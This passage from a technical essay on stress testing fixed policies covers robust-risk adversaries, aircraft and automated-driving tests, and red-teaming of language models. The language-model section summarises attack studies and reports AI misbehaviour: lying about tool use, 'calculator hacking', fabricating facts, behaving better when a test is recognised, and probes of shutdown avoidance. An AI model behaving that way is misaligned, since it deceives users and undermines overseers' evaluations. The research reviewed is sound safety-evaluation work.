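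### Charging the adversary for changing the model

The tester can also let the adversary choose any distribution over trajectories and charge it for departing from the nominal one. A common charge is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of log Q(τ)/P(τ) over trajectories drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. The adversary then solves

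max over Q of E_Q[L] − λ KL(Q‖P) = λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)]

where L is the loss and E_Q means an average over trajectories drawn from Q. To derive the right-hand side, write Z for E_P[exp(L/λ)] and define

Q*(τ) = P(τ) exp(L(τ)/λ) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L(τ) = λ log Z + λ log Q*(τ)/P(τ). Substituting this for the loss, the adversary's objective becomes

λ log Z + λ E_Q[log Q*/P] − λ E_Q[log Q/P] = λ log Z − λ KL(Q‖Q*)

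The last term is never positive, and it is zero only when Q = Q*. The maximum is therefore λ log Z, and the adversary reaches it by choosing Q*. Grand-Clément gives the equivalent formula for returns and calls the result the *entropic risk measure*. (His λ is the reciprocal of the one here.)

The maximiser Q* is the same tilted distribution that appeared earlier, whose peak is the answer to the textbook's weighted search. The textbook's adversary is in fact a restricted version of this one. If Q must put all its probability on a single trajectory, the divergence is −log P(τ) and the objective becomes L(τ) + λ log P(τ), which is the weighted score. An adversary that can spread its probability over many trajectories always does at least as well. For the policy with four trajectories, the results are:

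| λ | Loss on the best single trajectory | Its score | Value with a free choice of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 66.18 | 66.18 |
| 5 | 80 | 10.92 | 13.17 |
| 6 | 30 | 2.37 | 6.79 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.10 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 0 | −1.01 | 0.35 |

For small λ, both values approach 80. For large λ, the single-trajectory adversary chooses the safe run, while the other adversary barely changes P, so its value approaches the policy's ordinary expected loss of 0.30. More precisely, this value is close to the expected loss plus the variance of the loss divided by 2λ.

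Even at λ = 10, the tilted distribution gives the failure with loss 30 a probability of 17 per cent, so a tester sampling from it would soon see that failure.

The two adversaries also count failures differently. In the three-margin system with a crash penalty of 10 and λ = 1, the single-trajectory score is 10 + log 0.01 = 5.39. The distributional value is 6.94, almost exactly 10 + log 0.04663, where 0.04663 is the combined probability of all seven crashes. The distributional value therefore also reflects risk spread over many unlikely failures.

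Another advantage is that the divergence, unlike a density, doesn't depend on the units or scale of measurement.

The calculation is no harder than ordinary policy evaluation, because the divergence splits into one term per step, as Grand-Clément notes. With k steps left, the value is

Vₖ(s) = λ log Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) exp[ (ℓ(s, s′) + Vₖ₋₁(s′)) / λ ]

where ℓ(s, s′) is the loss on that step and the sum runs over the possible next states. This is backward induction with a smooth average in place of the maximum.

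### Limits on a whole run

A tester who can't justify a value of λ can instead limit how much the model can change. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of runs. For the four trajectories, it is about 30 for the worst 1 per cent of runs and 44 for the worst 1 in 100,000. Grand-Clément explains that CVaR is also the highest average loss an adversary can cause if it can multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most 1/α. CVaR, which people normally use to describe aversion to risk, therefore also describes robustness to this kind of error in the model.

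The factor applies to the run as a whole. At α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the three-margin system's crash probability, from 4.7 to 9.3 per cent. Applying the same factor separately at every step would make the set rectangular and simplify the calculation, but a three-step trajectory could then become up to eight times as likely, and the crash probability would rise to 12.9 per cent. Over 40 steps the gap could be far larger. The whole-run version avoids this compounding but requires tracking how much of the factor the adversary has already used.

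### How a rare failure becomes a common one

Limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence looks similar but treats rare failures very differently. Suppose the adversary may choose any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ 0.1 nat. Its best way to raise the failure probability from p to q is to multiply the probabilities of all failing trajectories by one factor and those of all safe trajectories by another. The divergence is then

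q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and setting it equal to 0.1 gives the highest failure probability within the budget:

| Nominal failure probability | Highest probability within 0.1 nat |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.68% |

An adversary can make a failure with a nominal probability of one in a million about 12,000 times as likely. Making the nominal probability a thousand times smaller cuts the resulting failure probability by less than half, because the ratio q/p enters the limit on the adversary only through a logarithm, and that logarithm is weighted by q, the fraction of runs that fail.

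Grand-Clément's *entropic value at risk* uses this kind of budget, with −log α as the limit, so a budget of 0.1 nat corresponds to α = 0.905. At that α, the adversary can raise a failure probability of one in a million to 1.2 per cent. CVaR at the same α lets the adversary multiply any probability by at most 1/0.905, which raises one in a million to only 1.1 in a million. A tester who reports a "robust" failure probability therefore has to say which kind of set produced it.

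Data can help to choose the budget. If the policy has completed 10,000 independent runs in the real environment without a failure, we can rule out a failure probability of 1.2 per cent, which would have produced about 120 failures. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is then about 3 in 10,000. Raising the probability from one in a million to that limit takes only 0.0014 nats, so a budget of 0.1 nat would be much too large. But 10,000 simulated runs from the nominal model would not justify a smaller budget, because they contain no information about how far that model is from reality.

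If the nominal model gives a failure zero probability, no finite budget will bring it into the analysis, because the divergence is infinite for any Q that gives it positive probability. CVaR also excludes it, because multiplying zero by 1/α still gives zero. The tester has to add such failures to the model before either method can account for them.

### When someone chooses the disturbance

A deliberate opponent's choices depend on where a policy is weak, unlike wind and sensor noise. In the example with four trajectories, the loss of 80 occurs in one run in a million. Suppose that in one run in 1,000, an opponent who wants the greatest loss can now choose any of the four trajectories. The loss of 80 then occurs in about one run in 1,000, and the expected loss rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Records from before the opponent appeared don't show this risk, however many there are.

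This change has a divergence of about 0.006 nats, so a tester could cover occasional opponents with a small divergence budget, as long as the nominal model gives their moves some probability. If opponents appeared in every run, the budget would have to be 13.8 nats. That is enough for the adversary to make the worst trajectory certain, which turns the analysis back into a worst-case search.

Updating the nominal model with records of past attacks helps only for a while. If designers repair the weakness opponents have been using, the opponents will move to another one, and the old frequencies will no longer apply.

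The tester can instead rank attacks by their cost to the attacker. The adversary then maximises L(τ) − μC(τ), where C(τ) is the cost of causing the trajectory and μ sets how much loss offsets one unit of cost. If costs add up over the steps, the path search for the most likely failure can also find the lowest-cost failure once the tester replaces −log T with the cost of each step.

Cost to an attacker and likelihood can rank the same disturbances in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker uses a false radio signal to hide an intruder from the collision avoidance system, and the equipment to send it costs $2,000. Under a model of independent faults, 40 seconds of false readings are far less likely than one second, but they cost the attacker almost the same because most of the expense is the equipment. The tester can represent this by adding one bit to the state to record whether the attacker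 already has the equipment.

The effort an attack takes is also uncertain, and it can fall quickly, as it did once people could carry out the ring attack on KataGo without a computer. It therefore seems sensible to estimate the effort needed to discover an attack separately from the effort needed to repeat it. Discovery effort matters most for a system with a secret design and few users, while repetition effort matters most for one that thousands of people can probe and discuss.

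The attacker may also want something other than the tester's greatest loss. A thief might want a delivery robot to stop in a quiet street rather than crash. In that case, the tester should use the attacker's gain to predict which attack will happen and the tester's own loss to judge how bad it would be.

Many real tests involve both an opponent and chance. Someone who sends a false signal to an aircraft can choose when to send it but can't choose the wind. The tester can let the adversary choose the signal, with a penalty for sending it, and draw the wind from the nominal model. The adversary then solves an MDP with random transitions, and its best plan responds to the wind as the encounter unfolds. Letting the adversary control the wind too would overstate the danger. Penalizing signals for being improbable would understate it, because an opponent has no reason to behave like random noise.

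## How does the distinction apply to language models?

Most users of a public chatbot make ordinary requests, but a few try to make it misbehave, and the developer often can't tell them apart in advance. Testers of language models therefore need both likelihood-weighted and worst-case analysis.

### The parts of the test

The fixed policy is the trained model after its developer has stopped changing its weights. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the model's next response. The environment supplies the user's messages, or *prompts*, and the results of any tools the model uses, such as web searches. The system under test usually also includes the developer's standing instructions to the model and any filters on its inputs or outputs.

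The model's sampling is another source of outcomes. A language model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software normally draws one at random. With *greedy decoding*, the software instead takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same response. With random sampling, the policy is randomised, and the tester has to decide whether an unlucky draw counts toward the likelihood of a failure.

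### Two probabilities

Write D(x) for the probability that a user sends prompt x, and q(x) for the probability that the model's response to x is harmful. The failure probability per message is then

Σₓ D(x) q(x)

Suppose one model always gives a harmful response to 1 prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest, while a second model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful response to any prompt. A tester who draws prompts from D and samples one response to each will measure the same failure rate for both. But a filter that blocks a few prompts would fix the first model and not help the second. Sending the second model any prompt 10,000 times gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful response, whereas repeating almost any prompt to the first model would never produce one.

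A search can go wrong if it uses only the probability of a prompt or only q(x), the probability that the model fails on that prompt. If it penalises improbable prompts but samples many responses and keeps the worst, it treats a response that appears once in a million samples as if it appeared every time. If it selects prompts only for a high q(x), it may return text that no user would write.

### No agreed distribution over prompts

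The aircraft tests used a nominal model fitted to radar records, but language model testers have no comparable model of D(x) that everyone accepts. Developers keep conversation records private, and people change what they ask when a product gains new abilities. A language model can compute a probability for any text, but this is the probability that the model would write the text, which may be very different from the probability that a user would send it.

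People can also word the same request in countless ways. Each exact wording has a tiny probability, so a tester who finds the single most likely failing prompt learns little about how often the request leads to harm. To learn that, the tester needs the total probability of harm across all the wordings.

The definition of failure is less certain too. Software can check whether two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other, but deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgment. Testers usually leave this to another language model, called the *judge*, whose mistakes affect the result.

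### Prompts that are both likely and harmful

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models that had been trained to continue text but had received no safety training. Each test starts from a harmless Reddit conversation. An adversary, also a language model, adds some text, and the model under test (the *defender*) continues it. The two alternate for three turns.

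The adversary's reward for each turn is

αU(defender's text) + ζU(both texts together) + γ log p(adversary's text) / length

where U is the probability that a judge, Llama Guard 3, assigns to the text being unsafe. The second term covers exchanges in which each part is harmless alone but the combination isn't. The third is the average log-probability per token of the adversary's text, and γ plays the part of the likelihood weight λ. To train the adversary, Hardy and colleagues had it write two continuations at each point, let the defender respond to both, and adjusted the adversary toward the one with the higher reward. They generated new pairs throughout training, so the adversary learned from the defender's responses to its latest attempts.

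With Llama-3.1-8B as the defender, they compared the adversary with four other sources of text. *Log-perplexity* is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower figure means more probable text:

| Source of the adversary's text | Average log-perplexity | Defender's responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, γ = 0.25 | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Llama fine-tuned on prompts that tend to lead to toxic text | 3.53 | 7.4% |
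| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Prompts that people wrote to provoke unsafe responses | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | 2.6% |

The improvement in success rate is large, but it comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, the success rate is 5.1 times higher and the inputs are 2.1 times more likely, but comparing ASTPrompter with any single method in the table does not give both figures. The fine-tuned Llama comes closest to ASTPrompter's success rate, and its text was slightly more probable. The factor of 2.1 seems to come from a comparison with AdvPrompter, and it applies per token.

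Averaging log-probability per token also makes differences in likelihood look small. ASTPrompter's log-perplexity is 0.6 above that of untuned Llama, but over 20 tokens that difference makes a text about 160,000 times less likely. Dividing by length can even reverse a ranking. A 10-token text with an average log-probability of −3 has a total of −30, and a 20-token text with an average of −2.5 has a total of −50. The reward favours the longer text, although the shorter one is nearly 500 million times more likely. But without the division, the adversary could improve its score just by writing less.

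The likelihood comes from the defender, so it measures how likely the defender would be to generate the text itself. That suits Hardy and colleagues, who want to find examples for safety training early in a model's development. The likelihood doesn't measure how often users would send such text.

Varying γ between 0 and 1 also produced the expected trade-off. Adversaries that gave less weight to likelihood caused more unsafe text, but with less probable prompts. Yet within each method's output, the more probable prompts succeeded more often. The two findings are compatible because a search that ignores likelihood can use prompts far from ordinary text to gain a little more harm.

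In a further experiment, Hardy and colleagues built adversaries from four models and tried each against all four as defenders. The adversary built from Mistral-7B achieved average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 against every defender, while the one built from the much smaller TinyLlama never exceeded 0.07. The choice of defender made little difference, so these scores mostly reflect how good each adversary was and are of very little use for ranking the defenders by safety.

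### How often one prompt produces harm

To measure q(x), a tester can keep the prompt fixed and sample many responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 openly harmful requests and five models that had received safety training. They used no tricks to get around the training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

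| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from about 5 requests to about 232, or 74 per cent of the harmful requests. A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence that the model will always refuse. The 74 per cent is not the rate at which the model gives harmful responses, because a request with a q(x) of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples.

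Drawing this many samples also gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If it mislabelled 1 harmless response in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce harm even if none did. But only 17.9 per cent of requests to Olmo appeared to produce harm, so if the judge made mistakes equally often on every model, its error rate could be at most about 1 in 50,000. That is too low to explain Llama's 74 per cent, although the judge could err more often on Llama's responses.

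Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 responses per request. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often. To alter the copy, they compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the copy's activations as it generates text.

The importance weights could become enormous over a long response, because each token multiplies the weight by the ratio of the original model's probability to the altered copy's. To limit the weights, the proposal can mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's and switch to the original entirely after a set number of tokens. If half of each mixture comes from the original, no token's ratio can exceed 2. If the proposal also switches after 10 tokens, all later ratios are exactly 1, so no response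 can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate failure probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. With plain sampling, 500 responses have only a 5 per cent chance of including a failure that rare. However, the tester needs access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders.

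Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An accurate q(x) for one wording is therefore a poor guide to q(x) for another, so the tester still needs a distribution over prompts.

Few evaluations draw enough samples to detect such rare responses. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) send each prompt 40 times and look for prompts that a model passes about half the time, because these are the most useful for comparing models. Forty trials are ample for that purpose, but a model that never fails a prompt in 40 trials could still have a 7 per cent probability of failing it.

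### From a test set to a deployment

A model may receive millions of times as many prompts in use as in testing, so its worst prompt in use will probably be worse than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how much worse in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call q(x) the *elicitation probability* and estimate the value that only one prompt in n exceeds.

Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the study of how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. They convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and assume that for high scores the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ, S(ψ), satisfies

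log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log q by the same factor. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. Then −log q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.89, which means that about one prompt in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability above 2 per cent. The tester can make this forecast without having seen any harmful responses, if they have another way to calculate the small probabilities.

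Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. About 72 per cent of the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been far off to make the average error so large.

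Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked each for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, where the prompts were ordinary instructions for business or medical assistants.

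Jones and colleagues extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts by assuming that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their longest forecast covers an increase of three orders of magnitude, so an extrapolation to billions of prompts would rely on the line staying straight well beyond the range they checked.

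### A distribution built for the purpose

If nobody can agree on D(x), a tester can construct one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method for this called RARETRAP, which uses a second language model, the *surrogate*. RARETRAP draws a short list of random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into points in the space where the surrogate represents tokens, one point per token position. The tokens nearest to those points form the prompt. The surrogate and the conversion define an exact distribution, so another tester can reproduce it.

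Small changes to the random numbers produce related prompts, so subset simulation can estimate the probability of the worst responses. Under greedy decoding, each prompt always produces the same response, so it either always fails or never does, and D(x) is the only remaining probability.

Eshra and colleagues tested language models separately for excessively long responses and for responses that repeat themselves, both of which waste computation. They tested ten models with published weights for both problems, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length only. Every model produced the behaviours they tested it for, and some estimates took as few as 200 prompts.

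But the construction doesn't require neighbouring tokens to form a sentence, so the prompts may not resemble anything a person would type. The estimates also varied substantially with the choice of surrogate. Eshra and colleagues say that the figures are controlled reference measures and do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. The figures are mainly useful for comparing models under the same distribution, and the ranking could change under another one.

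### Scoring the estimates

Comparing these estimation methods requires a way to score their errors, and the usual scores have trouble with rare events. A method that finds no failure may report a probability of exactly zero, for which any score based on the logarithm of the estimate is infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose the penalty

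B = ∫ᵣᵖ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

where r is the true probability and p the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets the relative cost of estimates that are too low and too high. Ignoring ε, α = 0 amounts to squared error, which penalises an estimate ten times too high 100 times as much as one ten times too low. The two penalties are equal at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the estimate that is too low incurs almost five times the penalty.

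Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often small models choose a given token, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their own method, which approaches the rare event in stages, performed better than the strongest alternative on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly the same on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the alternative could perform better because it tended to overestimate. A tester therefore has to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm before choosing a method. The experiments don't show whether either method works on models of commercial size.

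### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to real conversations can use them in place of a model of D(x). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. They take de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. Automated judges then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same judges examine real conversations with it, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

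They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions in advance. They revised the forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Here are five of the 20 rates, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Rate for the previous model |
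|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

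OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The median error for the 20 GPT-5.4 rates in the paper is also about 1.5, but assuming that every rate stays the same as for the previous model gives about the same error. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this assumption, but their test didn't support the prediction. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

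The simulation did better on large changes, where a forecast matters most. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 changes of this size across three releases, while the usual test got 7 right.

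To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the prompts now matched that deployment, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment the model encountered when it used its tools. Most of the largest errors came from this environment rather than from the distribution of prompts. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

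Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only network services, a judge trying to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent that perfect imitation would give.

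Real conversations have another advantage over prompts written for a test. Language models can often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of the prompts in each group of conventional evaluations. Even a fixed policy can respond differently to test prompts, so its failure rate on obvious tests may differ from its failure rate in ordinary use.

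Outsiders can't see OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to give a rough idea of which problems are common.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. The paper sets a less sensitive threshold, about 1 in 35,000, for noticing new kinds of misbehaviour after release. At that rate, the 700,000 conversations examined should contain about 20 cases. Williams and colleagues assume their audit finds any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. They support this with one successful example, a retrospective audit that would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's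 release.

### When the user is an attacker

A sample of ordinary conversations is a poor way to look for rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to adversarial testing, which it says is still necessary for such harms.

Malicious users are another reason to search for failures directly, because old conversations contain only the attacks that people tried on earlier models. Jones and colleagues object that optimised attacks can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. This objection is good when the harm comes from ordinary use, but much weaker when someone is searching for the same failures on purpose. They also object that an optimiser may miss a failure because it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets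 stuck, which still applies when users are malicious.

The useful measure of an attack is how much effort it takes to succeed, but many safety tests instead report the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries. If the limit is ten, a model that fails on the first try and one that fails only on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring the computation an attacker uses, by analogy with the *work factor* in computer security, the effort needed to break a system. They estimate the operations in one pass through a model as 2NL, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens, and add these up over all the passes an attack requires. They then plot the success rate against this total to get a *risk-compute curve*.

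The table gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, at which half of the attacks had succeeded:

| Model under attack | Search using the model's gradients | Another model rewrites the prompt | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
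| Same model with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Against the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient search used more than 17 times as much computation as the templates but succeeded within ten steps only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the templates. An attacker with limited computation would choose the templates. The extra safety training made the other two attacks need somewhat more computation but made the gradient search much more effective, so a single average across the attacks could hide a new weakness.

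Some of the measured resistance comes from using computation to measure the attacker's effort. One pass through the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 times as much computation as one through the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which probably explains much of the twentyfold increase for the gradient search. When an attacker uses a commercial service, the provider runs the model, so the attacker only pays subscription fees and risks losing the account.

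"Not reached" also means only that the attack did not reach 50 per cent within ten steps. Angell and colleagues found that some requests produced a harmful response only after thousands of samples, and an attacker could automate that many attempts.

Measuring an attack by its computation leaves out the human effort of discovering it, such as writing the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the computation needed varied up to fivefold between categories of harm within one model, so an attacker can sometimes cause a serious harm with little computation even when the average is high.

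## When does a failure found by an adversary count against the policy?

After a search finds a failure, someone has to decide whether the designers should act on it. Changing the policy may achieve nothing if the events behind the failure are too far-fetched to worry about, or if they are realistic but make the failure unavoidable, as when another car swerves into the lane a metre ahead.

### Could it happen?

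The simplest check is to replay the trajectory and watch it, which can quickly expose flaws in the simulator. Kochenderfer et al.'s *Policy Validation* mentions aircraft that converge at climb rates they may be physically unable to achieve. It describes such failures as worth understanding during design, even if the designers decide not to optimise the policy for them.

A trajectory's log-likelihood means little unless it is compared with those of ordinary trajectories of the same length from the same model. The three-state trajectory in the textbook's exercise has a log-likelihood of −11.18. Ordinary trajectories from the same model average −9.27, and about 8 per cent of them score −11.18 or lower, so this one is unremarkable. With 100 transitions instead of two, ordinary trajectories would average about −306, and no trajectory could score as high as −11.18.

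For most simulators, the tester has to find the ordinary range by sampling. One way is to simulate 1,000 runs from the nominal model, cut each off at the step where the failure occurred, and see where the failure ranks among them.

The total can still look ordinary when a run contains one extremely unlikely error. Suppose a run has 100 independent, normally distributed errors, of which 99 are ordinary and one is five standard deviations from the mean. About one ordinary run in 20 has a total at least as low, but only one in 17,000 contains an error that large. Comparing the largest error with those in ordinary runs helps detect such cases, and comparing the average error helps detect a persistent drift.

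All these comparisons assume the nominal model is right, so the tester also needs recorded data. If the failure depends on a sharp turn, for example, radar records can show whether real aircraft turn that sharply at that speed and altitude. Finding no example doesn't rule the turn out, especially if there are few records.

Experts can notice things missing from the data, such as a radio call that would have warned the pilot. A sensible way to consult them is to mix replays of the failures with recorded encounters and ask which are real. The replays should stop before the outcome is clear, because reviewers who know that a collision follows may judge the earlier events differently.

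### Agreeing on what is foreseeable

Engineers can also agree in advance on which events a system should handle. *Overview of P2846* (2022), by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road who could jump in front of the car at any moment. Human drivers rely on experience to decide what they can reasonably expect. The group's standard, IEEE 2846, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in their safety models.

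Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and expressed the assumptions as numerical bounds on how other road users move. Such a bound might limit how fast a pedestrian can accelerate sideways. The right values depend on the scenario. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose and validate them.

A tester can use these bounds as the allowed set in a worst-case search and count any failure within them against the policy. A failure outside them may still count, because the bounds reflect only minimum assumptions.

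### Could a careful driver have prevented it?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and physically separate opposing traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Foreseeability concerns what happens to the car, while preventability concerns how well the car could have responded.

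For some situations, the regulation specifies exactly what the system must avoid. When a slower vehicle cuts in at a steady speed, the system must avoid a collision if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The time counts from when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. At a difference of 12 m/s, the threshold is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. This is the distance a car needs if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The rule uses no probabilities, so a tester can check it with a worst-case search over the permitted cut-ins.

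An annex gives guidance on other critical situations by simulating a "competent and careful" human driver. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the situation is preventable. In one of the annex's two driver models, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g.

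At a speed difference of 12 m/s, this driver needs about 27 metres to match the other car's speed. If the gap is 22 metres when the cut-in becomes noticeable, the collision is unpreventable by this standard. But an automated system with the same brakes that reacts in half a second needs only 19 metres. The United Nations regulation acknowledges that automated systems may prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

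The driver models can also be worse than real drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in, taken from a study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three of the cases. A tester using that model would have excused an automated car for three collisions that people had avoided. However, the sample makes human drivers look better than they are, because near-crashes exclude the cases where people crashed.

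In June 2026, countries in a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to take effect in January 2027. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human comparison but wouldn't presume that any one method is best, so two manufacturers could classify the same collision differently.

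### Could any policy have escaped?

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, compare the policy under test with every possible policy instead of a human driver. Their models list the possible outcomes of each action but give them no probabilities. A state is *safe* if some policy can avoid failure from that state whatever outcomes occur. A safe state is a *bug* if the policy under test could still fail from it.

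To express this as a formula, let V^π(s) be 1 if s is a failure and 0 if it is a goal. In any other state,

V^π(s) = max over s′ of V^π(s′)

where s′ ranges over the possible outcomes of π(s). A run that goes on forever without failing also counts as 0. The best achievable value, V*(s), is the minimum of V^π(s) over all policies, and s is a bug when V^π(s) = 1 and V*(s) = 0. If a car accelerates toward a wall, the state is a bug. If an object could hit the car whatever it does, the state isn't. Jain and colleagues point out that earlier safety tests, including some by Koren, Lee and their co-authors, counted both kinds of failure as bugs.

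A bug state only shows that something goes wrong later, so they also define a *fault*, which is a decision that can take the system from a safe state to one where no policy can guarantee safety. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at the same altitude as an intruder that will not manoeuvre. As in the earlier climb example, it needs 12.5 seconds to gain 50 metres. The policy orders a climb with 10 seconds left:

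| Seconds left | Policy's action | Could a climb still gain 50 m? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | None | Yes | Bug |
| 13 | None | Yes | Bug, and waiting here is the fault |
| 12 | None | No | Not a bug |
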